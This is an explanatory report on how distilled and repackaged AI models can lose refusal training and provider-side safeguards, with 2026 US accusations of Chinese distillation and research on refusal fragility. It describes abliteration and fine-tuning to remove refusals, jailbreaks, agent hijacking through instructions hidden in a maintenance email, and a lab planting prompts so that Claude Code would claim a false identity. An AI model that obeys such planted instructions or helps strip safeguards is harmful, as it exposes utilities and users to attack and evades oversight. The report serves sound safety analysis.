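# Loss of safety controls in distilled and repackaged AI models, and the risk to critical infrastructure

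## Distillation, repackaging and the controls that can be lost

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, cost a great deal to build from scratch, so many cheaper models start from an existing one. A developer can train a new model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, or alter a model whose files are public and offer it as their own product. US officials say that Chinese companies have removed the safety controls from cheap models built from American ones, and that these models are spreading into services that Americans depend on. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), the press release that opened an inquiry in April, accepts that distillation can be legitimate but objects to models that reach the market "without the same safeguards".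 In a joint report that November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) compared the models to Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, which American operators had bought in large quantities before the US government acted.

Whether distilled and repackaged models lose their safety controls depends a good deal on which control is meant, because some were never part of the original model.

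### Distillation

A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), emits one token, and repeats the process. After "the pump has", a strong model might give 60 per cent to "stopped" and 25 per cent to "failed", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. If the model emits "stopped", someone reading the output sees only that word.

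Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 trained small models on data generated by large ones. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues instead trained the student to match the teacher's whole spread of probabilities. In the pump example, the student would learn that "failed" was a near miss. Engineers call this white-box distillation, and it requires access to the teacher's probabilities or internal states. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common refinement, in which the developer flattens both models' probabilities during training so that the teacher's relative confidence in the less likely tokens counts for more. Swift and Psounis also train the student to match the activity of the teacher's internal layers.

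Black-box distillation uses only the text that a teacher returns. Companies that sell access to a model through a programming interface (an API) usually withhold its weights and probabilities, so outsiders have to work this way. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the practical reality with models such as GPT-5 and Claude. The simplest method is ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a chosen set of examples. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, stores the answers, and trains the student to reproduce them. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) gives a small example, in which the student receives only 4,000 teacher responses and their prompts.

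Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, work on a larger scale, using answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 sampled prompts. They also add a stage in which another model learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and the student is rewarded for answers that pass as the teacher's. The students are Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models that Alibaba and Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so they start with whatever safety training those companies gave them.

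Policy writers use "distillation" more loosely. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also counts cases where a developer has the stronger model clean a data set or grade another model's attempts at a problem. A student model that gets only grades doesn't imitate the teacher's text, so it would be odd to say it had lost the teacher's refusals.

Much distillation is routine. Laboratories regularly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges this while accusing three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. CNAS's examples include Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions and published their weights, and OpenAI, which offers business customers tools for distilling its models. Distilled models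 appeal mostly because of their price and size. A small model can run on a workstation or a phone, which also keeps the user's data off other people's servers.

### Repackaging

Repackaging turns the model itself, rather than its answers, into another product, and most forms of it require the model's weights. Adam Hadley, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, distinguishes closed models from open-weight ones. Customers can reach a closed model only through its developer's interface, and the developer can update, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download. Anyone with enough computing power can run, change and share it, and nobody can recall it.

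A company can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own documents, merge its weights with those of a related model, or compress it to fit on a cheaper machine, usually by storing each number less precisely. Each of these produces a derivative, a model with altered weights. Even a well-meant alteration might affect the model's safety training. Renaming a model or rehosting it on another company's servers also counts as repackaging, but it leaves the weights, and therefore that training, unchanged.

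Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The House Committee on Homeland Security considers tracing such derivatives much harder than finding foreign equipment on a mast.

### Controls in the weights and controls on the server

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, such as a request for code that would break into a power company's network. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, so copying the weights file also copies the refusals, and altering the file may alter them.

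Provider-side safeguards run on the provider's servers and include input and output filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. CNAS sorts the signals a provider can observe into the content of prompts, the customer's identity, the network a request comes from, and behaviour over time, such as hundreds of accounts sending near-identical prompts. None of these safeguards are in the model's weights. Hadley points out in CTC Sentinel that someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware has no account and no content filter. There is also no provider to keep logs or cut off access.

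The company that provides a model may not be the one that developed it. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or none of it. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can also add its own filters, regardless of what the developer did.

A student model trained on another model's answers does not inherit provider-side safeguards such as account bans, so nobody can strip those safeguards out of it. The company that offers the student either builds its own safeguards or offers the model without them.

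Testers usually measure refusals by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. If testers send 200 such requests and the model fulfils 50, the rate is 25 per cent; a lower rate is safer. The rate is less reliable than it looks because it depends heavily on what testers count as fulfilling a request. Hadley, who uses a similar "compliance" rate in CTC Sentinel, distinguishes "hedged compliance", where the answer opens with a refusal but then supplies the full content. A careless grader would score that as a refusal. The rate also depends on whether testers state a harmful purpose or pose as researchers, and whether they allow jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals without changing the weights. Testers who run the model on their own machine measure its refusals, but those who use the developer's service may be measuring refusals and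 filters together.

A low attack success rate also does not show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, because the model may reliably decline to share it. Another model may comply with every harmful request but produce nonsense.

### One chain, from laboratory to utility

The table follows a composite chain from a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, to a water company.

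| Step | What there is at this point | Controls that can still be present |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | A closed model on its developer's servers | Refusal training and the developer's provider-side safeguards |
| Collected outputs | A file of prompts and answers | No working control, only the text of any refusals that the collector kept |
| Student | A model trained on that file | Refusals from the student's own earlier training, any that it learned from the file, and any that its developer adds |
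| Published weights | A file that anyone can download | The student's refusals; no provider-side safeguards for those who run it themselves |
| Altered derivative | A fine-tuned, compressed or merged version | Whatever refusals survived the change, and any new refusal training |
| Software product | The derivative inside an application | The remaining refusals, plus filters and logs that the product's maker adds |
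| Utility | The application at work in a water company | All of these, plus the company's own limits on what the software may read or operate |

Companies further down the supply chain can add controls back. A software firm can put filters around a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, and a water company can deny any model access to its pumps. But each company has to make that decision itself, and may not know which controls the model had already lost.

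One real product partly fits this pattern. Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool, disclosed that it had built its own model on Kimi, from Beijing's Moonshot AI, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses Moonshot and other firms of large-scale distillation. Someone would have to test Cursor's model to find out which refusals remain, because its origins alone don't establish that.

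There is less evidence for the last row. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a notice from the water sector's information-sharing body, relays the agencies' warning, which is not evidence that any waterworks runs such a model.

### How a control goes missing

Public statements about the loss of safety controls use several verbs interchangeably, although the verbs describe different events with different people responsible. According to the White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), distillers "deliberately strip" security protocols. Anthropic considers illicit copies "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and an article in Just Security warns that distillation "can erode" them.

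Some of the teacher's controls never transfer to the student. This is true of every provider-side safeguard, and it may be true of refusals. If the collector asked the teacher only about programming and mathematics, the answers may contain hardly any refusals for the student to learn from. The student's developer can still be at fault for not adding refusal training afterwards, even though nobody removed anything from the student.

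Other controls weakened when someone changed the model's weights for an unrelated purpose. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its customer letters can unintentionally make it more helpful to criminals, and may not notice unless it repeats the safety tests afterwards.

Deliberate removal is when someone sets out to stop a model from refusing requests. One method is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Another is abliteration (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration"), which removes the capacity to refuse by editing the weights directly and needs no training data. Hadley notes in CTC Sentinel that models altered to remove refusals circulate on the same public repositories as the originals.

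A jailbreak belongs in none of these groups, because the attacker gets past a control that is still in place.

Testers cannot distinguish these histories using only the finished model's attack success rate. To show erosion, they need the same model's rate before and after the change. To show that refusals failed to transfer, they need to test both the teacher and the pre-distillation student. To show removal, they need evidence of intent, such as a training set full of harmful answers or a download page that advertises the model as uncensored. A single model can also have more than one of these histories. For example, a developer might distil Claude's programming answers into a Qwen model, which picks up none of Claude's refusals and loses some of Qwen's own, and someone else might later abliterate the result.

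### Two directions of risk

Critical infrastructure means services whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, health care and banking. Politicians sometimes stretch the term. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), the two companies' choice of Chinese models is a threat to "critical infrastructure Americans use every day", though a home-rental site and a coding tool are not infrastructure in this sense. (A coding tool can matter at one remove, if a utility's suppliers write their software with it.)

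A utility's operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers, as opposed to the office IT that handles email and billing. A model that drafts replies to complaints about water bills is used in critical infrastructure but not in its operational technology. If the model fails, customers get bad replies, but the water supply continues.

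An outside attacker can use a model against infrastructure, for instance to look for weaknesses in a utility's network or to write code that exploits them. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) describes a closed-door exercise in July 2026 in which members of Congress rehearsed AI-enabled attacks of this sort. Missing refusals help such an attacker directly, as does the absence of a provider who might notice the misuse. Because the attacker can choose the model, this risk depends less on the average safety of cheap models than on the most capable one in circulation that will comply with harmful requests.

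The risk can also come from inside, when an operator runs the model in its own systems, perhaps without knowing which model its supplier chose. Refusals matter less here because an honest operator seldom asks for anything harmful. Plain error is a larger worry. The news article *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA* lists several forms of it, including invented facts and "drift", the loss of accuracy as new data departs from what the model was trained on. Another worry is agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that can act through other software, and hijacking one means making it follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, such as a line of text in a maintenance email. This can happen even when all the model's refusals are intact, and the attacker may well have used a model without refusals to draft the email.

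## What companies and governments say about stripped safeguards

Accusations about distillation often conflate three claims, each stronger than the one before. The first is that a company collected an American model's outputs without permission, the second is that the model trained on those outputs lacks the original's safeguards, and the third is that the company removed the safeguards on purpose. During 2026, US officials moved from the first claim towards the third, but almost all the evidence that they and the AI companies published concerned the first.

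### What the AI companies reported

DeepSeek was suspected of distillation as soon as it released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, in January 2025. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek pulling large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Mahmood (2026) said that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data to improve R1. But external data could mean many things, and this falls well short of admitting that DeepSeek distilled a closed American model.

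In a letter to the same committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models (Defense One, 2026). It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had hidden their traffic behind third-party routers. Taipei Times (2026) reports OpenAI's view that distillation often copies a model's capabilities without its safeguards, which makes misuse in biology or chemistry easier. As reported, this is a general remark about distillation, not a test result for R1 or any other model.

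Anthropic followed on 23 February with far more detail. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1 per cent of the total, which is fewer exchanges than Chi and colleagues collected from GPT-5-Chat for a single research paper.

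Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, who run large pools of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic identified the laboratories from IP addresses, shared payment methods, request timing and other metadata. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched the metadata of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

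Anthropic's disclosure is fairly good evidence of extraction. It is specific enough for the accused companies to dispute in detail, and both OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. Lawfare mentions one attack on Google's Gemini that involved 100,000 queries. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the logs. It shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities, while everyone else has to trust its account. The disclosure also contains much less detail about how the accused companies used the answers. Even Just Security, in an article that argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign improved a given model.

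Anthropic gave no test results and cited no experiments for its statement that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards. The statement is a reasonable prediction, and it is trivially true of provider-side safeguards. For refusals, the most useful part of the disclosure is its description of what the laboratories requested. They wanted coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning, and the sample prompt that Anthropic reproduces is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Such a request gives no grounds for refusal, so the collected answers probably contained few refusals. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which would transfer no refusals to the distilled model.

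All of this is consistent with the safeguards never having transferred. The disclosure contains no evidence that anyone removed a safeguard, yet the same passage includes a warning about dangerous capabilities spreading with "many protections stripped out entirely".

Anthropic saw signs that one laboratory, DeepSeek, was deliberately adding a restriction on what its models would say. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to use them to train its own models to steer away from such subjects.

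Anthropic has an interest in how people read its disclosure, because it competes with the cheap models it describes and supports US limits on chip exports to China. In the disclosure, it argues that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on extraction, so their rapid progress doesn't show that the export limits have failed. That argument needs more scepticism than the description of what the fraudulent accounts did, because the number of exchanges alone can't show how much the laboratories would have achieved without Claude.

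### From "unlikely to retain" to "deliberately strip"

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal departments a memorandum (NSTM-4). He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, run by foreign entities based mainly in China. He said the government would share information with American AI companies and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Defense One noted that he did not cite any specific companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), published after the memo, still described a debate based on disclosures by the targeted laboratories.

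The phrase "deliberately strip security protocols" caught on, but Kratsios's full sentence is weaker. As quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, Kratsios wrote that distillation campaigns "allow those actors to deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", which doesn't mean that anyone has yet done so. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reads the memo the same way, saying that such tactics "can" strip away guardrails.

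A day later, on 24 April, the State Department sent a cable to its posts around the world. Reuters obtained it, and the passage quoted in GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts* lacks the qualification. In that passage, the campaigns themselves "deliberately strip" the protocols. The sentence may only have been shortened, either in the cable or in Reuters' quotation. But the shorter version asserts that the stripping has happened, and the department was instructing its diplomats to raise the subject with foreign governments.

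It isn't clear what the assertion means in practice, because a student model never had its teacher's filters. But a developer could delete every refusal from the collected answers before training on them, or train away refusals that the student already had. The published quotations from the memo and the cable include no evidence of either, such as a filtering script or a doctored training set.

Kratsios also wrote that distillers could undo the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". This claim concerns political slant, which has little to do with whether a model will help someone attack a power grid. There is some evidence for it in Anthropic's observation about DeepSeek and censorship, and in OpenAI's complaint to Congress that DeepSeek's chatbot censored answers about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. Neither observation concerns security protocols,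 which Kratsios mentioned in the same sentence.

Some commentators also moved from the weaker claim to the stronger one. The earlier Just Security article first cites research suggesting that distillation "can erode safety alignment" and says that guardrails "do not necessarily transfer". By the end, it says that extracted capabilities will probably reach Chinese military and intelligence systems "stripped of safety constraints". Its author belongs to the Law Reform Institute, which has been making the legal case for sanctions.

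The administration's interest was partly commercial. The cable's stated purpose was to warn other countries about the risks of using models distilled from American ones, but those models also compete with American products at lower prices. In a memo quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios told federal departments that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", and the cable repeated the claim to foreign governments. The claim could help sell American models to customers considering Chinese ones. It also weakens the security argument a little, because a poorer copy is less useful to an attacker. Diplomacy may have played a part too, since the memo came three weeks before a planned summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, as The Next Web pointed out.

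### The September advisory

The most detailed official statement is the joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

The agencies list which American models each company used and what it wanted from them. Moonshot, for example, trained its Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 and its Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. StepFun used a range of Claude and GPT-5 models to make its Step 4 better at coding and acting as an agent. MiniMax planted instructions in its prompts to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

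The lists go well beyond what Anthropic had disclosed, but not all of the advisory is independent confirmation. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies rely on industry disclosures for the size of the proxy networks. The agencies also describe MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had already disclosed.

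Two of the agencies' claims go further than the evidence they present. They call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But they don't say what share of any model's training data came from American models, so a reader can't tell whether a given model would have been much worse without distillation. They also say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they present no direct evidence of this, as SecureWorld points out.

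The advisory does not appear to document any loss of safeguards. In its summary and its descriptions of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun, "safeguards" refers to the protections that Chinese companies evaded to access American models. The extracted capabilities range from legal work and creative writing to mathematics and software engineering. In those parts of the advisory, the agencies report no test of whether a student model refuses harmful requests and no comparison with its teacher. SecureWorld's long account of the remaining pages covers tactics and countermeasures and mentions no such finding. The summary that WaterISAC sent to water utilities doesn't mention one either. It described the advisory as outside the sector's usual concerns because the recommendations are for AI developers.

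The omission is odd, because outsiders can check for missing safeguards much more easily than for extraction. Only Anthropic can see its logs. But DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download a model and count its refusals, though they couldn't tell from the count why any were missing.

In the advisory, the agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model that R1 was built on. This seems impossible at first sight, because the twelve include Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which did not exist when V3 first came out in December 2024 or when R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek can't have trained the original R1 on either of them.

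Later versions explain most of this. DeepSeek released a new R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and the final V3.2 in December, so the agencies may be using "R1" and "V3" to mean whole families of models. The May version of R1 could have been trained on output from Claude 3.7, for instance, and V3.2 on output from GPT-5. The dates still don't fully match, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, at the end of September. Neither date would normally be called "mid-2025".

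Careless drafting seems a more likely explanation than invention. But the agencies don't say which version drew on which source. This matters for the best-known accusation, that DeepSeek built the January 2025 release of R1 from the outputs of American models, because only the older entries on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, can support it. A smaller oddity is that Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published as an open-weight model, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to collect its answers.

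The agencies were not neutral either. SecureWorld describes the advisory as part of a broader push by the administration and highlights a passage on DeepSeek's training costs. The agencies call the company's publicly quoted figure of $5.6 million "misleading" because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, but they give no estimate of their own. A rival's spending on its model is more a trade issue than a cybersecurity one.

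### Chinese replies and the question of motive

Chinese officials rejected the accusations each time. In April the embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "baseless allegations" and said Beijing attached great importance to intellectual property. In September foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed Chinese AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", as Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

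The commerce ministry responded differently on the same day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article by Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry's spokesperson called the American claims groundless. But the spokesperson also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

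The two replies are compatible but in some tension, because Mao presented Chinese models as home-grown while the commerce ministry presented learning from other developers' models as normal. Neither ministry offered evidence about how any particular company trained its models, and neither addressed safeguards in its reply, as reported. Both ministries also have an interest in protecting Chinese companies from sanctions.

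The companies could say much more. When Reuters asked about the State Department cable in April, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond. This is not an admission, but it left detailed accusations without an equally detailed answer from the people who know what went into the training data.

In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that talk of national security turns OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into "gatekeepers" that can raise barriers against their rivals. Xiao describes distillation as a common technique of uncertain legal status that American firms have used among themselves, and says Washington has recast it as a threat because China is catching up. As a result, Xiao argues, developing countries must either accept the rules of a few American suppliers or build their own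 models at great expense.

Much of this is plausible as an account of motives, but it does not settle whether distilled models are less safe. Xiao also leaves open whether the wider American case is true, using the phrase "whether fully substantiated or not". She was responding to a congressional report on how China acquires AI technology, and she may have an interest of her own. According to ASIS International, the report lists Tsinghua among the customers of services built on software that reroutes requests to American models.

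Some American critics have raised the question of hypocrisy. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, a competitor to Anthropic's Claude, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". An article in Just Security quotes him and argues that copyright owners can sue American laboratories in American courts, whereas the Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts to get round restrictions on access. It adds that the US government has a security interest whatever the companies' own record. The dispute affects how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it has no effect on which requests a student model refuses.

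The commercial motives matter more when judging evidence that outsiders can't inspect, and the case for extraction depends heavily on such evidence. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 15 April 2026, might help. It would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which entities had run extraction campaigns, by what methods and with what help from their governments. It would also create a public list of those responsible and allow, but not require, the president to sanction them. Just Security supports the bill, partly because the findings would give the public a source other than the targeted companies' own disclosures. As Just Security describes it, the assessment would cover the campaigns' economic and security consequences, but the description includes no requirement to test whether the resulting models still refuse harmful requests.

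## Why refusals may not pass from one model to another

The answers that the accused laboratories collected from Claude probably contained few refusals. When a student model is trained on such answers, its response to a harmful request depends mainly on the model it started from and on unintended side effects of the training.

### What the training rewards

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, write out a standard loss for developers who can see the teacher's probabilities:

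loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × divergence from the teacher

Cross-entropy measures how well the student predicts a reference text. At each position, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the actual next token. It is zero if the student was certain of that token and grows as the probability falls. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the student's probabilities for every possible next token with the teacher's, and is zero only when the two sets match. The weight α sets the balance between cross-entropy and divergence; Budathoki and colleagues use 0.5.

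In the earlier example of "the pump has", the teacher gives 60 per cent to "stopped" and 25 per cent to "failed". Suppose the reference text continues with "stopped", and the student gives that word 50 per cent and "failed" 10 per cent. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and does not depend on the probability the student gives to "failed". The divergence is about 0.19 (with all other tokens lumped together), partly because the student gives "failed" a lower probability than the teacher does. With α at 0.5, the loss is 0.44.

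Black-box distillation can't use the divergence, so only the cross-entropy remains, with the teacher's answer as the reference text. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) points out that this objective has no constraint to preserve safety.

Both parts of the loss are averages over the training file, so if the file contains no harmful requests, the loss does not measure how the student responds to them. If two students give identical answers to every coding question in the file, their losses are equal, even if one would refuse to help attack a power grid and the other would agree. Training therefore does not favour the student that refuses.

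Some students may still refuse harmful requests, depending on the model they were built on. A raw model that never had refusal training starts with no refusals, and harmless answers give the student no examples of refusing to learn from. If the student is built on a model that already refuses, such as the Qwen and Llama assistants, its refusals may persist, weaken or disappear, because training on harmless answers changes the same weights that handle harmful requests.

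If the file does contain refusals, the student can learn them. DeepSeek made some of its smaller models by training Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples from R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) notes that DeepSeek documents safety training for R1 but none for these students. The students still refuse some harmful requests. When the researchers started both students' reasoning with the same sentence, the two tended to agree on whether to refuse, possibly because both had learned from R1 to associate that sentence with refusing or complying. However, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students trained on the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini became less safe.

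### Where refusal sits in a model

Refusals are fragile partly because they depend heavily on the first words of a reply. According to research summarised in *ShallowDefend* (2026), a safety-trained model's token probabilities differ from the base model's almost entirely in the first few tokens. A reply that opens with "I can't help with that" tends to continue as a refusal, but safety training has much less influence once a reply has begun to comply.

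This seems to result from the usual training methods, and developers may be able to change it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a different training order that made unsafe tokens less likely throughout the reply. That order raised the average suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0, measured in log-probability.

Refusal also has a fairly simple basis in the model's internal activity. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers. On average, these numbers show a consistent difference between harmful and harmless requests, and in 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that this one difference largely determines whether a chat model refuses. Budathoki and colleagues saw it shift in some student models they had distilled on harmless data.

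*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and replies that a task is beyond the model's abilities. Each kind has its own pattern, although they share a common core, so describing refusal as one pattern is a simplification.

Both findings apply less clearly to models that reason before they answer, such as R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied requests where the model's reasoning strongly affected whether it refused. In DeepSeek's Llama student, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome, whereas in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the outcome became fixed more gradually. Across the four reasoning models they tested, suppressing the internal pattern increased compliance less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30 per cent.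 Results from older chat models may therefore overstate how easily a reasoning model loses its refusals.

### How harmless training can tip the balance

A modest shift towards complying can greatly reduce how often a student model refuses. Suppose, as an invented example, that a student opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 95 per cent of the time. The odds of refusal are 19 to 1, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is 2.94. Training on thousands of harmless answers that all open by complying then lowers the log-odds by 3, to −0.06, which corresponds to refusing about 49 per cent of the time. If every reply that doesn't open with a refusal fulfils the request, the attack success rate rises from 5 to 51 per cent.

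The same shift would hardly affect a student that initially refused 99.9 per cent of harmful requests. Its log-odds would fall from 6.91 to 3.91, and it would still refuse 98 per cent of them. Two students that look almost equally safe before training can therefore refuse at very different rates afterwards.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in a real model in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They took a model that refused harmful requests, trained it on 100 harmless examples containing no refusals, and compared its internal scores for refusing and complying words at the start of a reply. Before this training, the refusing words had the higher final score. Afterwards, their score still rose through the layers of the network, but the score for complying words rose earlier and went higher. The model had kept its refusal signal, which may be why a few safety examples were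 enough to restore the refusals.

It is still puzzling that harmless data can affect refusals at all. A model has billions of weights, and its refusals depend on relatively few directions of change among them, so a random update should miss those directions almost entirely. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if refusals depend on *d* directions out of *n*, only about *d*/*n* of a random update's squared length falls along them. With 10 directions and 7 billion weights, that is roughly one part in 700 million.

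However, real updates aren't random. Springer and colleagues argue that even if the first steps avoid the sensitive directions, the curvature of the loss can gradually bend the path of training towards them. Under their conditions, movement in those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of the movement. The damage therefore grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, and doubling the time multiplies this minimum by 16. The proof covers only early training and, in its simplest form, assumes a model that starts perfectly aligned. It doesn't predict how many training examples it would take to make a particular model's refusals fail.

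Guo and colleagues' results fit the broader idea that training examples can weaken refusals without conflicting with them. The researchers chose some training sets to conflict with the model's safety training as much as possible, some to conflict as little as possible, and some at random. All the sets weakened refusals to a similar degree. A developer who carefully removes anything harmful from a training file could still damage the student's refusals.

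### When traits pass through unrelated data

Research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data, suggests that harmless answers sometimes do carry information about the teacher's refusals. In the original experiments, published by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a teacher told to love cats continued sequences of numbers. The sequences contained no references to cats, but a student trained on them could start naming cats as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of such a reply.

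Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about when this must happen. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it in a form that needs only a little algebra. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that the teacher has since moved away from them by a small amount Δ. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs have changed by *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how sensitive each output is to each weight. A student that takes one small training step to match those outputs moves in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's movement is

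Δᵀ(*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖²

This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. Whatever prompts the training uses, the student's first step therefore either moves partly in the direction the teacher took or has no component in that direction. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, moving in that direction also gives the student some of the trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different derivation.

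The guarantee holds only if the teacher and student start from the same weights and the changes are small. The outputs the student copies must also reflect the teacher's change. Otherwise *J*Δ is zero and the student learns nothing from that change.

The theorem is compatible with the argument from missing refusals. The loss still doesn't cover harmful requests, but many different sets of weights could produce the same harmless answers, and training moves a student that starts from the same initial weights as the teacher towards the teacher's final weights. In principle this could make a student safer, because training on the outputs of a teacher that refuses more firmly should move the student towards firmer refusals.

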